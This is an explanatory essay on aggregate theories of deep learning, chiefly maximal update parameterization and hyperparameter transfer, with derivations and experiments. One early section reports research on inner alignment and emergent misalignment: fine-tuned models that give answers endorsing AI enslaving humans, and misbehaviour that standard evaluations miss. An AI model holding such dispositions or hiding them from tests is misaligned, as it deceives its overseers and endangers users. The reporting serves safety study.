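# Hyperparameter transfer and other predictive successes of aggregate deep learning theory

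## What aggregate theories of deep learning predict, and why it matters for learned behaviour

In hyperparameter transfer, engineers find good training settings on a small neural network, rescale them by a fixed rule, and use them on a large one without tuning again. The rule was derived mathematically, and theorists often cite it as proof that theory can be useful in deep learning practice. The theory behind it describes training through a handful of summary quantities and leaves out what any single part of the network does. Several other theories of this kind have also made correct numerical predictions. Nobody knows yet whether this approach could also predict how a trained system will behave, which is what matters most for AI safety.

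### How a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a list of numbers (the pixels of an image, or a coded piece of text), passes it through a series of layers and outputs another list, such as a probability for each possible next word. Each layer consists of units, which multiply the numbers they receive by their weights, add up the results and apply a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A layer's width is the number of units in it, and the network's depth is the number of layers.

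At the start the weights are random and the output is worthless. Training improves them with the help of a loss, a single number that gives the average error of the network's outputs on a set of examples. Write $\theta$ for all the weights together and $L(\theta)$ for the loss. The standard method, gradient descent, computes the gradient $\nabla L$, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way:

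$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

The factor $\eta$ is the learning rate. If it is very small, training takes far more steps than necessary, and if it is very large, each step overshoots and the loss can diverge. Computing the gradient over the whole training set at every step would take too much computation, so practitioners estimate it from a small random sample of examples, whose size is called the batch size. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate but requires more computation per step.

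Before training begins, a model's designers choose the data, the loss, and settings called hyperparameters, such as learning rate, batch size and width. Training then runs by itself, which makes the result hard to foresee. Daniel Kunin, a deep learning theorist at Berkeley, said in an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds work in the field, that the designers' choices shape the process that produces the model rather than going directly into the model.

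### Theories that leave the weights out

An aggregate theory of deep learning describes training through a few summary quantities, such as the loss or the typical size of the change in a layer's output. It does not track individual weights or circuits (groups of units that together carry out a recognisable computation). Large models have hundreds of billions of weights, so a theory that followed each one through training would be infeasible to build and probably of no use to a reader.

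The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, is an aggregate theory. Here $P$ is the pressure of a gas, $V$ its volume, $n$ the amount of it, $T$ its temperature and $R$ a constant. A litre of air holds more than $10^{22}$ molecules, and the law refers to none of them individually. Physicists derive it for an infinite number of particles, yet it accurately describes real, finite amounts of gas. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) use the law to explain a common technique in their field, letting the width of a network's layers go to infinity. In that limit, theorists can describe the units as a population without tracking each one. They hope that real networks are close enough to the limit for the results to apply to them too.

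The gas law also has no term for which gas is in the container, and this bears on learned behaviour. Equal amounts of oxygen and carbon monoxide at the same temperature and volume exert almost exactly the same pressure. Someone who knows $P$, $V$ and $T$ can calculate how much gas a tank holds but can't tell from these alone whether the gas is safe to breathe.

In April 2026 Simon, Kunin and their twelve co-authors proposed a name for the search for such theories, "learning mechanics", and argued that a scientific theory of deep learning is beginning to emerge. They rest the case on five bodies of work:

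- Some simplified networks have exact solutions. If one removes the nonlinear functions, for example, and picks convenient starting weights, one can show that the network learns the components of its task one after another, the strongest first.
- Limits such as infinite width make an intractable network simple. They have also revealed that a very wide network may or may not change its internal representations during training (a change that theorists call feature learning), depending on how its initial weights shrink as width grows.
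- Certain large-scale measurements obey simple equations, the best known being the power laws by which loss falls as models, datasets and computing budgets grow.
- Theorists can disentangle hyperparameters from one another and work out how each should change with the size of the network, as they did in the maximal update parameterization (μP), the rule behind hyperparameter transfer.
- Networks that differ in design or data often end up alike: two quite different architectures for generating images, when researchers fed them the same random noise, produced nearly identical pictures.

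Theories in this programme are meant to make numerical predictions about the average case that an experiment could refute. Much of classical learning theory instead proved worst-case bounds, which hold for any data but can be far from what happens in practice. An average-case theory describes the likely course of a typical run, with no guarantees about unusual ones. This is plainly more useful for picking a learning rate. The advantage is less clear for safety, where a rare action may be the one that does the damage.

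The programme is also young. Simon and colleagues warn that most large-scale statistics of a network follow no simple general law, or at least do not seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity. *A Quickstart Guide to Learning Mechanics*, an introduction for newcomers, says that progress as of 2025 consists mainly of "a few disjoint islands that are yet to be linked".

### Inner alignment

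A behavioural disposition is a stable tendency of a trained system to act in a certain way, including in situations unlike its training. A low loss does not settle which dispositions a system has. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the problem its standard vocabulary. The base objective is whatever criterion training uses to select among possible networks. Some of the networks that training finds may themselves run a search, over plans or actions, for options that score well on an objective represented inside the network. Such a network is a mesa-optimizer, and its internal objective is the mesa-objective. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. (Whether the base objective captures what the programmers wanted in the first place is a separate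 matter, outer alignment.)

Under the strict definition, inner alignment is therefore an issue only for networks that search. Hubinger and colleagues described the conditions that produce such networks as very poorly understood, and we should be able to forecast behaviour without first understanding them. A looser definition is more useful here, in which a system is inner-aligned if its dispositions match the objective that training rewarded, regardless of how it works internally.

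In their toy example, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. On these mazes, it is equivalent to an objective that gives the same reward for reaching anything red. Suppose the agent then goes off-distribution, that is, to inputs from a different source than the training data. The new mazes have blue doors, and red objects that are not doors. One agent goes to the blue doors. Another with an equally good training record navigates to the red objects as skilfully as before, so its ability has generalised but its objective has not.

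An aggregate theory that predicts training reward, however precisely, will give the same number for both agents. Another summary quantity might still distinguish them. For example, "reach red things" may be easier to learn than "reach doors", in a sense that a theorist could define and measure, but not by using performance on the training mazes.

### What a forecast of dispositions would be worth

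Training a model for one behaviour can also give it dispositions that its trainers did not expect. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give disturbing answers to unrelated questions, such as that AIs should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original model. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

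In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for example for teaching purposes. This model did not show similar misalignment. Since the code was the same in both training sets, they suspect that the apparent intent behind writing it produced the broader disposition. A theory that predicted the disposition would need to account for such differences in apparent intent.

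*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts failed to predict the effect in a pre-registered survey, whose design the researchers had fixed publicly beforehand.

Forecasts are useful even though developers can test a model once it exists, because tests can miss things. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless data into the harmful set, training on harmless data afterwards, and adding to the training data a prompt that makes the bad behaviour look permissible. With any of the three, a model can pass standard evaluations. It may still misbehave when a prompt resembles the context of the harmful training, and a tester who does not know which context to try will miss the problem.

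Testing also comes late, after the developer has paid for the run and taken its risks. Developers therefore try things out at small scale first. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) on hold that August while it used smaller runs to assess model behaviour and gather evidence of alignment. This resembles hyperparameter transfer but lacks the rule for rescaling. Without such a rule, results from small models can be misleading. Betley and colleagues found that misaligned answers were nearly absent in weaker recent models but made up about 20% of answers in GPT-4o and about 50% in the more recent GPT-4.1.

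### Two readings of the successes

Aggregate theory has made some correct predictions, but safety researchers want predictions of a different kind. How much should these successes encourage them?

On one reading, the successes of aggregate theories are early results of a theory that will eventually predict dispositions, because dispositions come out of the same training process as everything else. Soligo and colleagues offer a little support for this. They compared two ways a model could fit a narrowly harmful dataset, either by becoming harmful in general or by misbehaving only on the task at hand. The general solution reached a lower loss and held up better when they perturbed it. Loss and stability are aggregate quantities. If such quantities help determine which disposition a network acquires, a good theory of them might predict that disposition.

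On the other reading, the successes concern only quantities that are the same whichever function or behaviour the network learns. They would then be like the pressure of a gas, which doesn't reveal which gas is in the tank, and more of them would not help anyone predict what a network learns. Simon and colleagues divide the study of deep learning into physics, biology and psychology. They put a model's personality and goals under psychology, and call learning mechanics, their own programme, the level farthest from it. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's circuits, lies between the two and in their view connects them. This distance from psychology is compatible with either reading, though it hardly suggests that the theory will soon forecast a model's goals.

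The dispute is too general to settle in the abstract, and the answer may differ from one success to the next. Four questions bring it down to cases:

1. What did the theory predict? It may be a number, an exponent, or only the direction in which something moves.
2. What did somebody have to measure first? A prediction that needs one cheap measurement is worth more than one that needs most of the training run.
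3. Would other training data change the answer?
4. Does the prediction cover behaviour off-distribution?

On the third question, if the theory's prediction would stay the same with other data, the theory is robust and an engineer can use it without studying the dataset. For the same reason, it can't be used to distinguish two networks that learned different things. If the prediction would change, it is at least somewhat related to what the network learns, but that may not be enough to identify what the network learned. For example, harder mazes would change the agent's training reward, but the reward still wouldn't show whether the agent was pursuing doors or red objects. This is why the fourth question is needed.

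For all four, it matters whether the prediction came before the result. Suppose someone trains ten small models and fits the curve $L = aC^{-b}$ to their losses, where $C$ is the amount of computation and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The curve will pass close to the ten points, but this is weak evidence because the constants were chosen to make it do so. If the same person uses the curve to predict the loss of a model that needs a hundred times more computation, and only then trains it, the prediction can fail, though it still relies on the ten measurements. Calculating $b$ from the data and the architecture before training anything would be a greater achievement, and Simon and colleagues say that no existing framework can do so robustly across realistic settings.

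The experts in the survey failed to predict emergent misalignment in advance. The explanation based on lower loss and greater stability came only after the effect had been observed. It may well be right, but no one has yet shown that a developer can use it to predict, before training, which disposition a new narrow dataset will produce.

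## Setting the learning rate of a large network from a small one

Hyperparameter transfer predicts a good learning rate for a large network before that network is trained. If the rescaling rule, the maximal update parameterization (μP), is wrong, the large network learns badly or its loss diverges. Yang and Hu derived μP for plain gradient descent in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020). A year later, Yang, Hu and colleagues extended it to Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, in *Tensor Programs V* and tested it on language models with up to 6.7 billion weights.

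The full proofs are long, but the rule follows just from how fast a sum grows with the number of its terms.

### A toy problem

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Some are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel, and their sum has a typical size of $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the task is to choose a constant $c$ that minimizes the average of some function $f$ of the rescaled sum:

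$$F_n(c) = \mathbb{E}\, f\big(c\,(x_1 + \dots + x_n)\big)$$

The best $c$ depends on $n$, and the right choice is $c = \alpha/\sqrt{n}$. By the central limit theorem, the rescaled sum then approaches a normal distribution as $n$ grows, with a variance $\alpha^2$ that doesn't depend on $n$. The best $\alpha$ therefore approaches a fixed value, so one can find it with a small $n$ and use it for a large one. If $c$ stayed fixed instead, the rescaled sum would spread out without limit as $n$ grew, and if $c = 1/n$, it would shrink to zero.

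If the best constant for $n = 100$ is $c = 0.2$, then $\alpha = 2$. For $n = 10{,}000$, the same $\alpha$ gives $c = 0.02$. Reusing $c = 0.2$ would make the rescaled sum ten times too large.

Yang and colleagues use this problem as an analogy for hyperparameter tuning. The number of terms $n$ corresponds to the network's width, the random numbers to its initial weights, $c$ to a hyperparameter such as the learning rate, and $f$ to performance after training. Choosing a parameterization is like choosing to tune $\alpha$ rather than $c$.

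But one has to rescale every hyperparameter that interacts with the others. Suppose the sum is multiplied by $c_1 + c_2$, and an engineer sets $c_1 = \alpha_1/\sqrt{n}$ but leaves $c_2$ fixed. The best $\alpha_1$ is then $\alpha - c_2\sqrt{n}$, which diverges as $n$ grows because $c_1$ has to make up for the error in $c_2$. So a hyperparameter with the correct scaling can look wrong in experiments if another one has the wrong scaling.

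### Why weight updates need a different factor

A hidden unit in a layer of width $n$ receives the sum

$$h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} W_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is now the output, or activation, of unit $j$ in the layer before, with a typical size of 1, and $W_{ij}$ is the weight between the two units. We want $h_i$ to have a typical size of about 1 at every width. If it grows with width, the numbers eventually exceed what the computer's number format can hold, and if it shrinks, the signal fades.

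At the start of training, the weights are random and independent of the activations, so the $n$ terms partly cancel, as in the toy problem. Each weight should therefore have a typical size of $1/\sqrt{n}$ (a variance of $1/n$), which is already standard practice.

Training then changes the weights. For one step of gradient descent on one example, the change is

$$\Delta W_{ij} = -\eta\, g_i\, x_j$$

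where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $h_i$. Suppose the next input produces activations $x'_j$. The update shifts what unit $i$ receives by

$$\Delta h_i = \sum_{j} \Delta W_{ij}\, x'_j = -\eta\, g_i \sum_{j} x_j\, x'_j$$

If the next input is the same as the last, every term in the final sum is a square, so nothing cancels and the sum grows as $n$. Two different inputs usually produce correlated activations, so the average term is not zero and the sum again grows as $n$. Each weight should therefore change by about $1/n$. At width 10,000, the initial weights would be around 0.01 and the changes around 0.0001. The changes are a hundred times smaller but affect $h_i$ about as much, because their contributions add up while those of the initial weights mostly cancel.

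The output weights $V_j$ have to start at about $1/n$ if the activations are to change by about 1. Gradient descent moves each activation in proportion to its output weight, since that weight determines how much the activation affects the output $\sum_j V_j x_j$. After one step, the changes in the activations line up with the weights, so the terms of $\sum_j V_j\, \Delta x_j$ no longer cancel. A size of $1/\sqrt{n}$ would be fine for these weights as well at the start of training, but the first step would then change the output by about $\sqrt{n}$. The initial variance is therefore $1/n^2$, compared with $1/n$ in standard practice.

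The same correction doesn't apply to the initial weights of hidden layers, even though the activations become correlated with those too. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the expanded version of the paper, illustrates why with a simple case. It multiplies a random matrix $A$, whose entries have variance $1/n$, by the vector $A^{\top}\mathbf{1}$ (where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones), which depends heavily on $A$. Each entry of the result is a sum of $n$ squares, which is about 1, plus a random part with variance of about 1. The result does not grow with width, so the correlation is harmless in this example.

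### The rule as a table

Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, so every weight moves by roughly the learning rate at each step, regardless of the gradient's size. The learning rate should therefore equal the desired change in each weight, which is $1/n$ for hidden and output weights. For input weights, the learning rate can stay constant as the network gets wider, because each unit in the first layer sums over a fixed number of inputs, such as the pixels of an image.

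With SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training on small random batches), the right learning rate also depends on the size of the gradient. Since the output weights are about $1/n$, the gradients of the hidden and input weights are also about $1/n$. Hidden weights should change by about $1/n$, so their learning rate can stay the same as $n$ grows. Input weights should change by about 1, so their learning rate has to grow in proportion to $n$. The gradient of an output weight is an activation, of size 1, so its learning rate has to shrink as $1/n$.

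The table gives the version from Yang and colleagues. The engineer tunes the master learning rate, $\eta$. The brackets show standard parameterization where it differs.

| | Input weights and biases | Hidden weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial variance | constant | $1/n$ | $1/n^2$ ($1/n$) |
| SGD learning rate | $\eta n$ ($\eta$) | $\eta$ | $\eta/n$ ($\eta$) |
| Adam learning rate | $\eta$ | $\eta/n$ ($\eta$) | $\eta/n$ ($\eta$) |

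(An appendix to the 2022 version gives an Adam learning rate proportional to $n$ for input weights. This contradicts the main table and looks like a slip, since Adam already moves each weight by the learning rate itself.)

The Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, requires one more change. At each position in a text, it computes two vectors, a query and a key, each with $d$ components. The product $q \cdot k$ of one position's query and another's key determines how much information passes between the two positions. Standard practice divides this product by $\sqrt{d}$. This is correct at the start of training, when queries and keys are unrelated. During training they become correlated and the product grows in proportion to $d$, so μP divides it by $d$. If a developer widens the model by adding attention heads (parallel copies of this mechanism) rather than enlarging each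 one, $d$ and the factor stay the same.

Suppose an engineer tunes a Transformer of width 256 with Adam and finds that a learning rate of 0.004 works best. The target model has width 8192, 32 times wider. Its hidden matrices and output weights get a learning rate of $0.004/32 = 0.000125$. Its input weights, which in a language model are the vectors that represent each word, keep 0.004. Its initial hidden weights are smaller than in the small model by a factor of $\sqrt{32}$, or about 5.7, and its initial output weights by a factor of 32.

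No single learning rate could do this, because 0.004 everywhere would make each update to a hidden matrix 32 times too large, and 0.000125 everywhere would make the word vectors learn 32 times too slowly. An engineer who tunes one learning rate for the whole network has to compromise between the two errors, and the compromise gets worse as the network gets wider. Yang and colleagues therefore expected μP to produce better large models as well as reduce the compute needed to tune them.

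Programmers can easily implement the scaling incorrectly. *Tensor Programs V* recommends checking for mistakes by training networks of several widths for a few steps and plotting the average size of the activations in each layer. If the size rises or falls steadily with width, the implementation has a mistake.

### Two infinite-width limits

The theory behind keeping numbers at a reasonable size also describes what happens to a network as its width goes to infinity, where the choice of parameterization has a larger effect.

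Yang and Hu studied a whole family of parameterizations, in which the initial weights of each layer, a fixed multiplier on those weights and the learning rate all vary as powers of $n$. Some members of the family are useless because the activations blow up. In others the learning rate is so small that the network's function never changes. Yang and Hu proved that each of the rest approaches one of two kinds of limit, and never both. (The proof is for particular smooth nonlinear functions and assumes that the number of training steps does not grow with width.)

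In the first kind, the features (the activations of the last hidden layer) freeze. In a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units and output weights of size $1/\sqrt{n}$, a step of gradient descent in the neural tangent parameterization changes each hidden activation by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which goes to zero as the network gets wider. The output still changes by about 1, because each of the $n$ units contributes about $1/\sqrt{n} \times 1/\sqrt{n} = 1/n$. The network can therefore fit its training data even though each unit's activation barely changes.

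Training then follows a simple equation. If the network trains on input $\xi_t$ at step $t$, its output on any other input $\xi$ changes as

$$f_{t+1}(\xi) = f_t(\xi) - \eta\, K(\xi, \xi_t)\, \mathcal{L}'_t$$

where $\mathcal{L}'_t$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on $\xi_t$. The function $K$, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how similar two inputs are. It depends on the architecture and on how the weights are initialized, and training does not alter it. Theorists like this limit because they can solve it, and they have used it to predict how well some networks generalize.

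The second kind of limit has feature learning. In the same network, let the output weights have size $1/n$ and let the learning rate of the input weights grow in proportion to $n$. Each activation now changes by about 1, and the output changes by about $n \times 1/n \times 1 = 1$. The fit to the data improves about as fast as before, but the internal representation now also changes in a way that depends on the data.

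In modern practice, developers first train a model on a large general dataset and then adapt it to a narrower task, which works because the first stage taught the model useful features. In the neural tangent limit, the features after the first stage are the same as random ones, so a developer who trained a new output layer on top of them would gain nothing from the first stage.

Yang and Hu computed the neural tangent and feature-learning limits exactly for Word2Vec, which learns a vector for each word so that similar words have similar vectors. In the neural tangent limit, the vectors for American cities and states were essentially random, while in the feature-learning limit the cities separated from the states. On a test of word analogies (which word is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman"?), the infinitely wide feature-learning network beat the neural tangent limit. It also beat networks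 of finite width, whose scores came closer to its score as they got wider.

Under standard parameterization, a fixed learning rate leads to neither limit because activations blow up with width. Dividing the learning rate by $n$ in every layer prevents the blow-up, but then the features don't change during training in the limit. Yang and Hu tested the claim about blow-up on networks with two hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. As they had predicted, the largest learning rate that worked fell as one over the width under standard parameterization and stayed constant under μP.

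Other parameterizations also have feature-learning limits, but μP is the one in which every layer's weights change as much as possible without a blow-up, hence "maximal update". In the others, at least one layer stays at its initial weights in the limit. That layer's learning rate affects a real network but not an infinitely wide one, so the limit is a poor guide to the best value. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that μP is the only parameterization that allows hyperparameter transfer across width. The original classification covered only SGD, and *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extends the analysis to adaptive optimizers such as Adam.

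### The original experiments

The theory predicts that the best learning rate changes with width under standard parameterization but not under μP. Yang and colleagues tested this by training networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, using SGD for 20 passes through the data. Under standard parameterization, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8192, and the widest network did very badly, or diverged, at the narrowest network's best learning rate. Under μP, the learning rate that was best at width 128 was also best at width 8192.

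They repeated the comparison with Transformers of widths 128 to 8192, trained with Adam on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The best learning rate shifted with width under standard parameterization and held steady under μP. Even when each model had its own best learning rate, the widest standard models were worse than μP models of the same width. This is expected if a single learning rate is a compromise between layers.

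A second group of experiments tested whether transfer saves compute. For a German-to-English translation model with 40 million weights, the same amount of compute allowed 5 trial settings on the full model or 64 on a version a quarter as wide. The researchers ran each kind of search 25 times and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Transfer mainly made the search more reliable. Compared with direct tuning, it raised the median score from 35.00 to 35.33 and the 25th percentile from 33.62 to 35.27. When the researchers copied the small model's settings under standard parameterization, without μP, training diverged.

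BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights, was a harder test. The researchers tried 256 random combinations of settings on a model with 13 million weights, which together took about as much compute as one full training run of BERT-large. With the best combination, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned published version. Its accuracy on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another rose from 86.3% to 87.0%. The settings for BERT-base, a model with 110 million weights, came from the same search.

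The largest experiment used the 6.7-billion-weight version of GPT-3, which has width 4096. The small model had width 256 and about 40 million weights. The search took 467 training runs, 350 of them on 4 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or piece of a word) and 117 on 16 billion, while the large model trained on 300 billion. Since the cost of a run is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, the search cost

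$$\frac{40\text{M} \times (350 \times 4\text{B} + 117 \times 16\text{B})}{6.7\text{B} \times 300\text{B}} \approx 0.07$$

or 7% of the large run. The resulting model had a validation loss (the loss on text held out from training) of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a re-run with GPT-3's original settings. On most tasks it did about as well as the published GPT-3 model with 13 billion weights.

This is the most quoted of the results and also the least well controlled. The researchers later found that the re-run baseline had mistakenly used a different type of attention from the μP model. The μP model had also diverged repeatedly because some numbers became too small for the 16-bit format, so they switched it to 32-bit arithmetic but left the baseline at 16. They did not have the resources to repeat the baseline. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the attention or the precision rather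 than from better settings. The experiment shows that settings from a model 168 times smaller were good enough for a 6.7-billion-weight model, but it is weak evidence for how much μP improved the result.

The sweeps over learning rates are a better test of the theory, since each compares the same architecture on the same data at different widths. The GPT-3 run also relied on transfer across training length, which the theory does not cover, because the settings had to carry over from 4 or 16 billion tokens to 300 billion. The paper's support for this kind of transfer, as for transfer across batch size and the length of the text passages, is purely experimental.

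### Exponents from theory, constants from measurement

μP fixes how settings change with width. When the width doubles, for example, the Adam learning rate of the hidden matrices should halve. One can calculate this from the architecture and the optimizer before training anything. The calculation does not give the learning rate at any particular width. In the worked example above, 0.004 had to come from experiments at width 256. In the GPT-3 experiment, the search settled on a master learning rate of 0.006, initial weights 2.5 times their default scale and a multiplier of 10 on the word vectors. The theory supplied none of these numbers.

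In terms of the four questions from the introduction, the prediction is a set of exponents and the claim that the best learning rate will not change with network size once they are applied. Using the prediction requires first measuring the best learning rate on a small model. For GPT-3, this took hundreds of runs, but they used little compute compared with the large run.

The exponents would be the same for practically any training data, because the derivation's only assumption about the data is that different inputs produce correlated activations. So the rule is the same for an agent that learns to reach doors and one that learns to reach red things, even though the reason for choosing μP is feature learning. The theory ensures that the features change by an amount that does not shrink with width, but it does not determine which features result. *Tensor Programs V* similarly describes the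 best hyperparameters as a "coarse" variable that settles at modest widths, and the network's function as a "fine" detail that is still changing at those widths. The exponents also give no information about behaviour off-distribution.

The constants may well depend on the data. Yang and colleagues say that the results of one search can be used for models of different sizes, but may not carry over to different data or tasks. They also exclude hyperparameters that mainly prevent overfitting, such as dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and weight decay. How much of these a network needs depends on the amount of data as well as on its size, so a rule based on size alone can't set them. For the same reason, they do not generally recommend the method for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small dataset. Emergent misalignment came from this kind of fine-tuning,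 so the best-tested case of aggregate prediction does not cover the setting where predicting a model's dispositions would be most useful.

### Did anyone need the theory?

Sceptics of deep learning theory think that engineers could have found μP, the theory's best success, by trial or from a very simple model. They also think that people who train large language models make little use of it. If they are right, μP would be poor evidence that theory can give practitioners knowledge they would not otherwise have.

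The part about a simple model is largely right. *Tensor Programs V* itself contains one, a network with a single hidden layer, no nonlinear function, and one number as input and output. Its output is $f(x) = (V \cdot U)\,x$, where $U$ holds the $n$ input weights and $V$ the $n$ output weights. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate 1, the output is

$$f(x) = \big(V \cdot U + \theta\, U \cdot U + \theta\, V \cdot V + \theta^2\, U \cdot V\big)\,x$$

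where $\theta$ is a number that does not depend on width. Under standard parameterization the entries of $U$ have size 1, so $U \cdot U$ is about $n$ and the output blows up. With the μP learning rates, the second term becomes $\theta\, U \cdot U / n$ and the third $\theta n\, V \cdot V$, and both are about $\theta$. A few lines of algebra thus account for the input and output columns of the SGD table. The model has no hidden matrix, but the counting argument about sums that grow as $\sqrt{n}$ or $n$ takes care of that, and it doesn't need the long proofs either.

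However, a simple linear model is also an aggregate theory, since it tracks only the typical size of a few quantities. The objection therefore shows that the heavy mathematics was unnecessary for finding the rule, but not that the aggregate approach was. The mathematics still matters for proving that the limits exist and classifying them.

The evidence on trial and error is more mixed. Practitioners had found parts of the rule. GPT-3's developers lowered the learning rate for larger models, and fairseq, a widely used software library for translation models, already scaled its word vectors consistently with μP. Google's T5 models, which ranged from 220 million to 11 billion weights, all trained with the same settings. *Tensor Programs V* suggests that their optimizer, Adafactor, may explain this, because its updates shrink with width and so come closer to the right size than Adam's do.

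Nobody seems to have put the pieces together by experiment, though. Before μP, people still usually divided attention by $\sqrt{d}$ and used one learning rate for all layers. The toy problem with two constants suggests a reason. Someone who corrects one setting at a time while the others remain wrong will see that setting's best value drift, and may conclude that the correction failed. An engineer could still measure the best learning rate at several widths and fit a curve. This would work for the learning rate of a given architecture, but the mismatch between layers would still hurt the resulting model.

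Simon and colleagues, who count hyperparameter transfer among theory's practical successes, concede that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". Some developers have nevertheless published models trained with μP. Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, used it for part of its Cerebras-GPT series in 2023, and the team behind the small MiniCPM language models used it in 2024. In 2025 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi used a customised version for its Falcon-H1 models, the largest of which has 34 billion weights. None of these was the most capable model of its time. *Tensor Programs V* had ten authors, five of whom worked at OpenAI, so at least one leading company knew the method early. It is hard to tell from outside whether OpenAI or its competitors still use μP, because they publish little about how they set their learning rates.

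## Why hyperparameter transfer works at ordinary widths, and where it fails

The theory behind μP describes infinitely wide networks, but engineers tune on networks a few hundred units wide. Under μP, the best learning rate should approach a fixed value as width grows, but the theory doesn't predict how fast. If the best learning rate came close to that value only at a width of a million, the theory would still be correct, but a search at width 256 would be useless for choosing the learning rate of a much wider network.

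In the experiments, the best learning rate barely changes between widths 128 and 8192, even though wider networks keep reaching a lower loss. The falling loss means these networks can't be that close to the infinite-width limit, so an explanation of transfer has to account for why the learning rate settles at much smaller widths than the loss does.

### A proof for linear networks

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) gives the first proof that the best learning rate converges as width grows in networks with many layers. The proof covers linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between layers. It assumes that only the hidden matrices are trained, by gradient descent on the whole dataset, with average squared error as the loss.

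After one step, each hidden matrix equals its initial value plus a term proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. The network multiplies these matrices together, so its output is a polynomial in $\eta$. As width $n$ grows, the output at initialization goes to zero under μP, and so do all the terms in $\eta^2$ and higher powers. For training input $x_i$ this leaves

$$f(x_i) = \eta\,\frac{D}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} K_{ij}\, y_j$$

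where $D$ is the number of hidden matrices, $m$ the number of examples, $y_j$ the correct output for example $j$, and $K_{ij}$ the inner product of inputs $i$ and $j$ divided by their dimension. The loss is now a parabola in $\eta$, and its lowest point is at

$$\eta_\infty = \frac{m}{D}\,\frac{y^\top K y}{\lVert K y \rVert^2}$$

At width $n$, the best learning rate differs from its infinite-width limit $\eta_\infty$ by at most a constant times $n^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling the width halves the bound. Under standard parameterization, the best learning rate for the first step instead goes to zero as width grows.

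From the second step on, the higher powers of $\eta$ no longer vanish. Hayou proved that the best learning rate still converges to a positive constant if the limiting loss has a single minimum, but obtained no rate, so the convergence rate is known only for the first step. The bound for that step seems loose. In an experiment with widths from 128 to 8192, the best learning rate converged at about the predicted speed up to width 1024 and then faster, which Hayou can't yet explain.

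Hayou also trained nonlinear networks with Adam, which the proof does not cover, and the best learning rate again transferred. Near the end of training, the range of almost equally good learning rates widened, so getting the order of magnitude right was enough. Transfer may therefore succeed partly because the learning rate found on a small model doesn't have to be exactly right for a large one.

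### Curvature that stays the same across widths

The best learning rate might stabilize at ordinary widths because it depends on only part of the loss's shape. On a parabola with curvature $\lambda$, gradient descent converges fastest at a learning rate of $1/\lambda$ and diverges above $2/\lambda$. For a network, the analogue of $\lambda$ is the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights.

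In *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024) tracked sharpness while training small image networks on CIFAR-10. Under μP, after a rescaling for width, the sharpness curves of narrow and wide networks nearly coincided throughout training, while the loss curves started together and drifted apart. The researchers used a network of width 4096 to approximate the infinite limit. The gap in loss between it and narrower networks grew roughly as training time to the power 0.6 or more, while the gap in sharpness shrank towards zero. Under the neural tangent parameterization, in which features stay fixed during training at infinite width, sharpness fell as width grew and the best learning rate did not transfer.

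Part of the reason hyperparameters transfer at ordinary widths can be shown mathematically for a two-layer linear network. A few summary quantities, such as the network's overall linear map, are enough to describe its training. Under μP, width does not appear in the equations for how these quantities change. It affects only their starting values, which at width $n$ differ from their infinite-width values by about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

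Noci and colleagues found the same link between stable sharpness and transfer in larger models, including GPT-2, but it is a correlation, and they do not rule out other influences on the best learning rate. In many of their runs, sharpness rose to about $2/\eta$ and stayed there. This threshold depends on the learning rate $\eta$ and not on width, so networks of different widths that reach it at the same learning rate will have about the same sharpness, even if that learning rate is a poor one. Similar sharpness across widths therefore doesn't explain on its own why one learning rate is the best.

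### When transfer saves compute

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out how fast the best setting has to converge for transfer to be worthwhile. Let $\phi_n(\nu)$ be the final loss of a network of width $n$ with hyperparameter $\nu$, let $\nu_n$ be the best value at that width, and write $\infty$ for the infinite-width limit. They define three gaps:

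- The loss gap, $a_n = |\phi_n(\nu_n) - \phi_\infty(\nu_\infty)|$, is the difference in loss between a well-tuned network of width $n$ and a well-tuned infinite one.
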